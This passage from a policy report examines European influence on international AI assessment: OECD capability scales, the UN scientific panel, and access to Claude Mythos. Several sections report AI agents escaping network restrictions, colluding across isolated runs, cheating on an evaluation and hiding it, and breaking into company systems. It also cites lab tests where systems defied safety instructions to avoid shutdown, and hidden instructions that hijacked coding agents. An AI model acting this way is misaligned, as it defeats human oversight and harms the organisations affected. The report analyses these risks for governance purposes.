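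According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the experts assign the highest level at which AI performs reliably, using test results where suitable tests exist. They rely more on their own judgement for abilities that lack formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction. Each rating describes the best AI in that area, so ratings in different areas may describe different systems. In the first ratings, AI reached level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and learning and memory, and level 2 in the other five areas.

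The experts finalised those ratings in November 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o3 and seven months before the indicators were published. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, while the published rating for problem solving was still 2. Both can be right, because the contest covers one kind of problem and a rating requires reliable performance on many. But readers could not tell whether newer models also deserved a 2 or the OECD had not rated them yet.

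The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which appeared on a Commission website, lists keeping the ratings current as one of the project team's two priorities for the year. So far the indicators have been more useful for studying work than frontier risk. For instance, the OECD (2026) used them to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI.

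### Four scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) uses the indicators to describe four possible futures. It draws on a review of evidence available up to October 2025, interviews with nine experts and extensions of existing trends. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the results. The group had already run scenario exercises and surveyed its members by 2024 (OECD, 2024).

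For software, Hobbs and colleagues used METR's measurements of task length to estimate the longest tasks the best systems would complete in at least half of attempts in mid-2030. Task length is the time a task takes a human expert.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software task in mid-2030 | Problem-solving level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | 2 |
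| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | 4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | 5 |

The estimate for stalled progress proved too low within a year of publication, because the best models were often finishing day-long tasks by December 2026. The estimates for the other scenarios remain possible.

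Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to their scenarios. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but considered a much wider range plausible. This is a fair account of what experts know, but it leaves ministers to decide how much to spend preparing for each future. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers a narrower range, in which progress slows, continues or takes off but does not stall.

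The paper came out on the same day as the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues devoted several pages of the report's section on AI capabilities by 2030 to the four scenarios, and used them to argue that governments should plan for more than one outcome. They left out the capability levels and most of the task-length estimates, but kept the descriptions and the historical comparisons, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly until about 1960 and then levelled off.

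The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page correctly presents this work as a contribution to the Safety Report, but people involved in the Safety Report also helped with the work. Hobbs and colleagues thank both lead writers of the Safety Report and two members of its secretariat. Their nine interviewees included Bengio, six of his senior advisers, and a researcher at AISI. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, had no obvious connection to the Safety Report. Where the two publications agree about the future, their views therefore come mostly from the same people.

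### Europe's part in the OECD's work

The EU had its largest role in the work on incidents. Irina Orssich of the European Commission and Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia were two of the expert group's four co-chairs, and the other two worked for American government bodies. At least 13 of the 44 experts whom Perset and colleagues thank by name came from EU institutions or from governments, companies and other organisations in the EU. They included a Dutch privacy regulator and a representative of CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies.

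Some of the OECD's wording on incidents also seems to come from the EU. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined a serious incident partly by disruption to "the management and operation of critical infrastructure", and it required companies to report breaches of laws "intended to protect fundamental rights". Both phrases appear in the OECD's 2024 definition. The Commission in turn said it wanted to align with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework when it published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents in September 2025.

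Europeans had a smaller part in the scenarios. Michael Schönstein, a German government official, was one of three co-chairs of the group that reviewed them. Two of the nine interviewees, Fredrik Heintz and Susan Leavy, work at EU universities, and three work in Britain. The AI Act predates both the scenarios and the capability indicators, so neither could have shaped its text.

### Whether shared terms need testing behind them

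The OECD's definition of an AI system is good evidence that a government can gain lasting influence without an AI laboratory. Once lawmakers have put a term into a statute, companies and courts learn to work with it, and changing it becomes difficult. The AI Act still contains the phrase about autonomy that the OECD approved in 2019. Delegates needed legal and technical knowledge to write it, but not access to an unreleased model.

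Sceptics can reply that a definition only names risks that somebody else has found. This objection is stronger against the OECD's definition of a hazard than against its definition of an AI system. If a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test, for example, that counts as a hazard only if it could plausibly lead to harm. To judge this, testers have to find out how often the model does it and which abilities it is hiding.

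The OECD's own plans support the sceptics. Its staff intend to start developing new tests in 2027 for abilities that existing ones cover poorly. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* compares this ambition with PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. Ministers pay attention to PISA because it gives them results for their own students that they cannot get elsewhere. An AI scale that relies on other people's tests and expert opinion lacks that advantage. Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser to the Safety Report, argues in the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that more reliable tests would let policymakers act faster and more confidently.

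Adoption by others is by far the strongest of the four signs of standing here. EU and California legislators used the OECD's definition of AI, and the incident definition is a rare case of EU wording that spread through an international body. The EU also had some influence over the agenda, because a Commission official helped to lead the group that decided which harms count. It shared that influence with the United States, and the influence mostly concerned the format of reports rather than which frontier risks governments discuss.

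The OECD's work has not given Europe any known access to models or private records. In December 2026, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, by Catherine Régis, Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, still described a gap between what policymakers know and what the industry knows. It linked to the monitor for an account of agents that had escaped from several companies, but the monitor's information about such escapes came only from the press.

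Lawmakers changed statutes to match the OECD's definition, which counts as a change in government conduct. There is no comparable case of a developer changing a model because of an entry in the monitor or a level on a capability scale. After the Hugging Face breach, members of the US Congress proposed a law that would let the government shut down dangerous models. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), they were responding to OpenAI's own disclosure.

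## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Most of the world's governments can vote in the UN General Assembly but not at the OECD. The Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325. Spain and Costa Rica were the "co-facilitators", responsible for steering the negotiations towards an agreed text. A first draft from March 2025 called for an annual report on trends in AI research, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025).

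Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the panel. Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any such channel. Oweke, who now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so this is one side's account. He does not describe what individual European governments argued.

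The richer countries largely got their way. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends the experts, the General Assembly appoints them, and governments have no formal part in writing or approving what they publish. Both sides wanted the panel to be independent of the AI industry and UN agencies to provide only administrative help. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies, and provides "substantive support" if the panel asks.

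### The appointment vote

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 proposed members. The UN press office reported that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Earlier that month, the US government had also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report.

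No EU state voted against the list or abstained. Cyprus spoke for the EU, its members and 15 other countries, including Switzerland, and said that scientific excellence and independence would be essential to the panel's legitimacy. Britain's delegate agreed and urged the panel's members to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

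Ukraine joined the EU's statement but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. It cited his senior post at a state-owned bank as a possible conflict of interest.

### The European members

The panel's members serve until February 2029. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists ten nationals of EU countries and one Briton:

| Member | Nationality | Field | Main post listed |
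|---|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Imaging, robotics and health | Google DeepMind |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | Philosophy of technology | University of Vienna |
| Anna Korhonen | Finland | Language AI | University of Cambridge |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Effects of AI on society | Princeton University |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Alignment and governance of frontier AI | Meta |
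| Román Orús | Spain | Quantum computing and AI | Multiverse Computing |
| Johanna Pirker | Austria | Computer science | Munich and Graz technical universities |
| Piotr Sankowski | Poland | Algorithms | IDEAS Research Institute |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | AI agents and generative AI | Salesforce |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Machine learning and causal inference | ETH Zurich |
| Sonia Livingstone | Britain | Children's rights online | London School of Economics |

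EU nationals therefore hold 25% of the seats, although EU countries make up 14% of the UN's membership. Adding Britain brings the share to 27.5%. The panel has no Swiss member, but Schölkopf and an Egyptian member, Mennatallah El-Assady, teach in Zurich.

Nationality is a rough guide to the experience members bring to the panel. At least three of the ten EU nationals work in Britain or the United States. Nickel, who works for an AI developer, is the only European whose profile mentions alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

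Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies. Three of them, Barral, Nickel and Savarese, are EU nationals, and the fourth, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, is an Ethiopian who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. These four may know more than their academic colleagues about how companies build and test models. But the EU had told the General Assembly that the panel's legitimacy depended on its independence, and most of the members whose jobs invite doubts about that independence are EU nationals.

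### A report written in six weeks

The panel first met in person in Madrid in April, after Spain offered to host. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The two described their method to governments in June, in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members chose among seven working groups, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. A smaller editorial team, with at least one volunteer from each group, made urgent decisions.

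Each group covered one domain:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, wider systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Ressa said at the launch on 1 July that the members had written the report in about a month and a half. They did not have time for the rounds of outside review that the Safety Report goes through. In June, Bengio was still considering a way to consult experts outside the panel.

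The members affirm that they broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. Ressa told governments that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. She also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part.

The report's description of an AI system closely follows the OECD's definition. The panel's members also cite a study of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as a basis for assessing AI's effects on human rights. Published research thus brought European regulatory practice into the panel's evidence without a government having to press for it.

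On frontier risk, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached these main conclusions:

- There are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would also make loss of control more likely.
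- Attackers can turn agents against their users. In one study, hidden instructions got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.
- Some developers now limit the release of models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside has to verify the results.

Most of these conclusions would be familiar to readers of the Safety Report, but the people who agreed to them include nationals of the United States, China, Russia and Iran, whose governments agree on very little about technology. A minister in a country that distrusts Western institutions therefore has less reason to dismiss the conclusions than if they had come from a report with a British secretariat.

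### Why the panel does not recommend policy

The General Assembly asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to the UN transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because the panel had refrained from making them.

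This is a sensible division of labour, but the members did not keep to it strictly. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and that agentic AI "demands action". They also suggested national and regional safety institutes, which comes close to recommending that governments acquire testing capacity. The co-chairs could have described the arguments for and against an international testing body without endorsing one.

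The panel depends on other people's tests, as in its report's box about the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile blog post, traces the claims about Mythos to two Anthropic web pages and a Mozilla post by a participant in Anthropic's programme for early users. The claims may well be right, but the panel had reviewed only what others had published and had no means of verifying them. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, nevertheless described the report's findings as "independently verified" in the UN announcement.

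### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, and the United States sent a White House adviser to speak about AI adoption and economic growth.

Roberto Viola, the senior Commission official for digital policy, delivered the EU's statement. According to Brookings, he called for an independent scientific baseline that governments could trust and cautioned against a race to the bottom. The statement is consistent with the EU's position since the vote in February. It also serves the EU's interests, because the EU regulates models built elsewhere and an agreed account of the risks would make its rules look less like protectionism. But the General Assembly had already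 set up what Viola was asking for, so the statement shows the EU's support for the panel rather than its influence over it.

Other governments had different priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China had told the General Assembly in February that capacity-building should be a core issue for the panel. Governments have no way to direct the panel, so neither China nor the EU can insist on its preference, but both can repeat it whenever the co-chairs brief the Assembly.

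The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel's first full annual report is due in time for it. Before then, the members plan briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The brief on governance instruments matters most to the EU, because it could include the first global assessment of whether measures like those in the AI Act are effective.

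### The UN panel, the Safety Report and the IPCC

Bengio leads both AI assessments, and their accounts of frontier risk are similar. They differ more in how they work:

| | Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks from frontier AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change |
| Timing | Full editions about a year apart, with shorter updates | Annual reports and thematic briefs | Cycles of six to seven years |
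| Who writes | Experts chosen by the chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Experts, under leaders appointed by governments |
| What governments do | Nominate people who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and question the co-chairs | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries |

Governments have less formal influence over the UN panel's text than over the Safety Report, where 29 nations can at least comment on a draft. A European official who wants a section on fundamental rights has a recognised way to ask Bengio's writers for one, but no equivalent at the UN panel. The UN panel still covers rights, along with several other subjects that the 2026 Safety Report dropped, so in this case it addressed more of the EU's concerns.

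The obvious alternative is the IPCC's process, in which governments approve summaries line by line. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this the climate panel's sharpest independence problem, because governments can change how scientists summarise their own findings. Oweke says that scientists lose credibility if governments interfere too much, but that governments may ignore scientists who work in complete isolation. He also notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

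For AI, the delay from line-by-line government approval would probably be a bigger drawback than the lack of government endorsement. The UN panel published its September brief 26 days after the main outside investigation of the incident the brief covers. Delegates from 193 states could hardly have approved each line in that time, and the United States, which opposed the panel's creation, could have delayed them further. But no government has endorsed the brief, so any government can disregard it without contradicting itself.

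### What the September brief concluded

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions. They communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps.

The panel published its first thematic brief, about this incident, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It called the brief an "advance unedited version". Thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to Oweke.

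The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio explained in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that researchers had long expected it to require three conditions:

1. The system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended.
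2. It is capable enough to pursue that goal.
3. Its environment allows it to.

He said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. To explain the first condition, the panel described two ways training can go wrong. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself. If training rewards either behaviour, the system may learn to do more of it. A more capable system may also be better at finding such loopholes and hiding what it did.

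The panel's immediate lesson was that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more worrying lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. Better network security would fix the first problem, but it might not fix the second if future agents can understand their safeguards and plan around them.

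The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. But they wrote that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. They went further in their press release, writing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one incident, even with the wider research the panel cites.

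The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Even AISI, which has good access to several developers, would have this problem. This favours international assessment, because a panel that collected incident records from many countries could spot patterns that a laboratory would miss, if companies and governments shared the records.

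### What the panel could see for itself

The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an outside investigation and earlier research. It did not investigate the incident itself.

Its best evidence came from the outside investigation. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another American AI safety organisation, to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

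Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Many of the key events happened in that week, but the panel's account begins in May, so for most of the period the panel had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. Hugging Face's account provides a partial check, because the company has its own records of the break-in and little reason to protect OpenAI, but it cannot show what happened inside OpenAI.

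Only OpenAI had the full records of how it trained and rewarded the agents, how it meant to keep the runs apart, and whether similar behaviour had occurred in weeks that the investigators did not study. A tester with access to the model could find out whether it would behave the same way in a more secure environment. These gaps matter most for the panel's second lesson, because outsiders can recognise poor network security from its results but need to know about the training to explain why the agents acted as they did.

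In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market. If so, the EU had no right to a report on one of the most serious AI incidents so far, and its experts, like the UN's, had to wait for OpenAI to publish.

### Misalignment or corporate negligence

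Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel drew the wrong lesson and that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They argue that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery, and that legal liability already gives governments a suitable response.

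Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel interpreted the agents' written reasoning. They regard such reasoning as plausible text and warn against inferring intentions from it. The panel cautioned that words such as "cheat" and "try" did not imply humanlike minds, but elsewhere it wrote that agents had "willingly" risked losing a reward to benefit the group.

The two accounts are closer than they appear. The panel acknowledged the security failures and wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment. It also discussed liability, but noted that courts would have to settle what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to cover. The accounts disagree mainly over whether a careful company could have prevented the incident with existing methods. Liability might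 be enough if it could, but if training keeps producing agents that look for ways around the rules, even a careful company has a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Tests of similar agents in well-secured environments might resolve this disagreement, but more literature reviews are unlikely to.

### Bengio at the Security Council

Two days after the brief came out, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. In the speech, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe both before training it and before deploying it. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

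Bengio publicly recommended policies within days of publishing a brief that deliberately offered only options. He is entitled to do so, and he did not present his views as the panel's findings. But he had warned in July that recommendations would politicise the panel, and a government that dislikes licensing may not distinguish between the panel and its best-known member.

The speech shows that the panel's subject had reached the UN's most powerful body. How much the panel contributed is uncertain. Bengio welcomed calls that week from the Secretary-General and many national leaders to control frontier AI, but those leaders had been reading about the incident for weeks before the brief appeared, and Bengio was already one of the world's most prominent scientists.

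### Independence without published rules

In their July article, Tucker and colleagues had raised a more basic objection about the panel's transparency. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of members' interests and did not explain how it chose its priorities or settled disagreements. Tucker and colleagues said none of this was evidence of improper influence. Dignum also had a stake in the panel's success, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

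They also pointed out that the panel was inconsistent in warning that developers assess their own models and then relying heavily on material from developers or people close to them. This criticism is fair for the box on Mythos, but less fair for the estimate, which the critics also cite, that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every few months. METR, whose measurements appear in the report, works outside the AI companies.

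Oweke traced many of these problems to the vague resolution that governments adopted because they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel. The resolution did not even establish how the panel would set its rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides on conflicts of interest, the preparation of reports and the roles of experts. At the UN panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must settle these matters themselves while leading 40 people who mostly meet online.

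Ressa responded directly to Oweke at the June briefing, which he attended. She said that members had felt the pull of governments and of an industry-funded field, and had "held the line". Their commitment, she said, was to each other and to humanity. She acknowledged the problem honestly, but outsiders can't tell from a promise of good faith what happens when a member's employer is the subject of a brief. The panel gave a clearer answer on one point in its September press release, saying that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

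Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues call it the most transparent of three international examples and think the panel should follow it. A European government could propose the same for the panel without seeking influence over the science. Germany and Spain, as donors, could start by publishing the terms of their own contributions.

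### The Geneva summit of June 2027

Geneva will host the next in the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the scientific content as the Swiss government's delegate.

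The panel's annual report should be ready for the New York dialogue in May, which would give the Swiss hosts a recent scientific assessment about a month before their own meeting. They could ask leaders to respond to particular findings, such as the lack of a shared system for reporting incidents. Governments, companies and researchers can also hold preparatory events, so EU institutions can contribute even though Switzerland is outside the EU.

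The official theme, however, is broad enough to cover almost anything. The Swiss government describes the framework as deliberately open, and earlier hosts moved the summits away from safety towards growth and access. The General Assembly has not yet given the Dialogue a mandate beyond its second session, so the Geneva summit could become the main place where governments discuss the panel's work, or governments could ignore the panel there.

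### What Europe has gained from the panel

Europe's clearest gain is influence over the agenda, mostly through procedural roles. Spain helped write the panel's mandate, hosted its Madrid meeting and pays part of its costs. Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, and Switzerland will choose what leaders discuss in June 2027. None of these roles required a testing laboratory. But they don't let governments decide what the experts conclude, and when the richer countries kept governments out of the drafting, they also gave up a way Europeans could have influenced those conclusions.

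There are early signs that others are taking up the panel's findings. Participants in a July meeting that Brookings helped organise saw views of AI risk converging across international forums, and partly credited the panel's report and the Safety Report. The EU can cite the panel in support of its rules, and other governments may find that more persuasive than a Commission document. However, none of the panel's findings on frontier risk is distinctively European.

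The panel is not known to have gained access to models or private records. After the most important incident of the year, OpenAI opened its offices to three researchers from organisations that study how models behave, while the panel's 40 experts read the result. No developer or government is known to have changed its conduct because of the panel's work, although the September brief is only a few months old.

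## Who was allowed to test Claude Mythos in 2026

When members of the UN panel described the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos, they had to rely on what others had published. Several European governments and EU bodies wanted to examine the model themselves. Britain had tested it by mid-April 2026, but the EU had to wait until September, although both had nominees on the Safety Report's advisory panel. The dispute is the closest thing so far to a natural test of whether helping to write assessments gets a government access to models. These were the main events:

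| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners, and AISI tests it and publishes results |
| 11 May | The Commission welcomes OpenAI's offer of its own cyber model but still has no access to Mythos |
| 28 May | Commission officials are due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco |
| Early June | Anthropic offers the EU access |
| Mid-June | The US government bars foreign users from Anthropic's newest models |
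| July | The US government lifts the ban on one of them, Fable 5 |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first |
| About 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI |
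| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request |
| 2 December | AISI publishes a report that covers a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 |

### The first tests

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a model that could find security vulnerabilities better than most people. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the company believed the model could make large AI-powered cyberattacks more likely. It therefore shared the model only with 12 American technology companies and about 40 other, unnamed organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

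The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes "an ongoing collaboration" with Anthropic in which its staff tested pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview for any tendency to sabotage safety research. About a week after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published results on the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI cautioned that it could not be certain the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

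A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, and a second one in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate had doubled. But no model had completed the second simulation before, so AISI had good evidence of some improvement.

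Agencies elsewhere in Europe knew much less. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not tested it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office had regular discussions with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, but did not say whether those discussions covered Mythos.

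Three of the experts who commented at the time had worked on the Safety Report. Bengio said he was deeply concerned that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Privitera said Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier models, and Schaake called for rules on disclosure and oversight. All three were heard publicly because of their expertise, but none is known to have had access to the model.

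### What each body had in April

The AI Office was AISI's nearest equivalent in the EU. The table compares them around the time Anthropic made its first decision.

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in all |
| Budget | £100 million in public funding | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Testing record | Research on more than 30 frontier systems | Joint exercises with other institutes |
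| Arrangement with Anthropic | Research collaboration with early access | Code of practice, which Anthropic had signed |
| Power to demand access | None | None until August |
| Security partner | National Cyber Security Centre | ENISA |
| Role in the Safety Report | Runs the secretariat | Supplies the EU's nominee |

The staff figures and AISI's funding come from The Decoder. The number of systems comes from the AI Security Institute and covers about two years of work. The staff totals make the two bodies look more alike than they were, because the AI Office has many duties besides safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told a Polish member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (cited in Pisonero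 Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

In autumn 2025 the AI Office had unfilled leadership posts, rigid pay scales and a recruitment process so slow that candidates took other jobs. AISI can pay more than standard government rates and has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Security clearances are hard to compare from public information. AISI is part of a British government department and gets help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Commission serves 27 countries, so a company worried about leaks could reasonably see it as the riskier partner.

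AISI has never had the power to compel a developer to share a model, and the AI Act gives the AI Office that power only from 2 August. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the law, told Politico that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. Her explanation may be too simple, because under EU guidelines even a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service offered in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

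Seats on the Safety Report's panel do not explain who got access. Germany and the EU both had seats, but Germany's BSI got only conversations. The United States had left the panel by February, yet American agencies could use Mythos, and the US government soon had a say over who else could. AISI's role as the report's secretariat may have helped it get access, but AISI also tests models.

### How the EU got access

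The European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on 6 May, which Anthropic declined to attend because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. She also said her office's analysis of the model showed significant capabilities, especially in cybersecurity. Her staff could make that judgement from published evidence and conversations with the company, much as assessment writers would, but they could not use the model to look for weaknesses in European systems.

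Some officials thought the lack of access mattered less than the headlines suggested. Hans de Vries, who has served on ENISA's management board, said companies were already using less advanced models to fix their own vulnerabilities. Despina Spanou of the Commission argued that the EU should prepare for a group of such models and not neglect basic defences. Both points are sensible, but they are about protecting Europe, not verifying a developer's claims.

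OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic, offering the Commission, EU governments and businesses access to its cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, in May. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May, when spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not reached the same stage.

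Chandler (2026), in *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*, used AISI's results to argue that European institutions could now protect themselves about as well with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos. The comparison is only approximate, because the gap is small and OpenAI was offering the EU a specialised version of the model. But no EU body had produced comparable results.

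Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen in May, asking that ENISA be given access to Mythos. Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about the model and ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Anthropic made the EU an offer in early June, but the EU lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the loss to an American export control directive, which covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public with extra safeguards. The ban also applied to Britain, despite AISI's results. The government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for an exemption over a weekend, but a source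 close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

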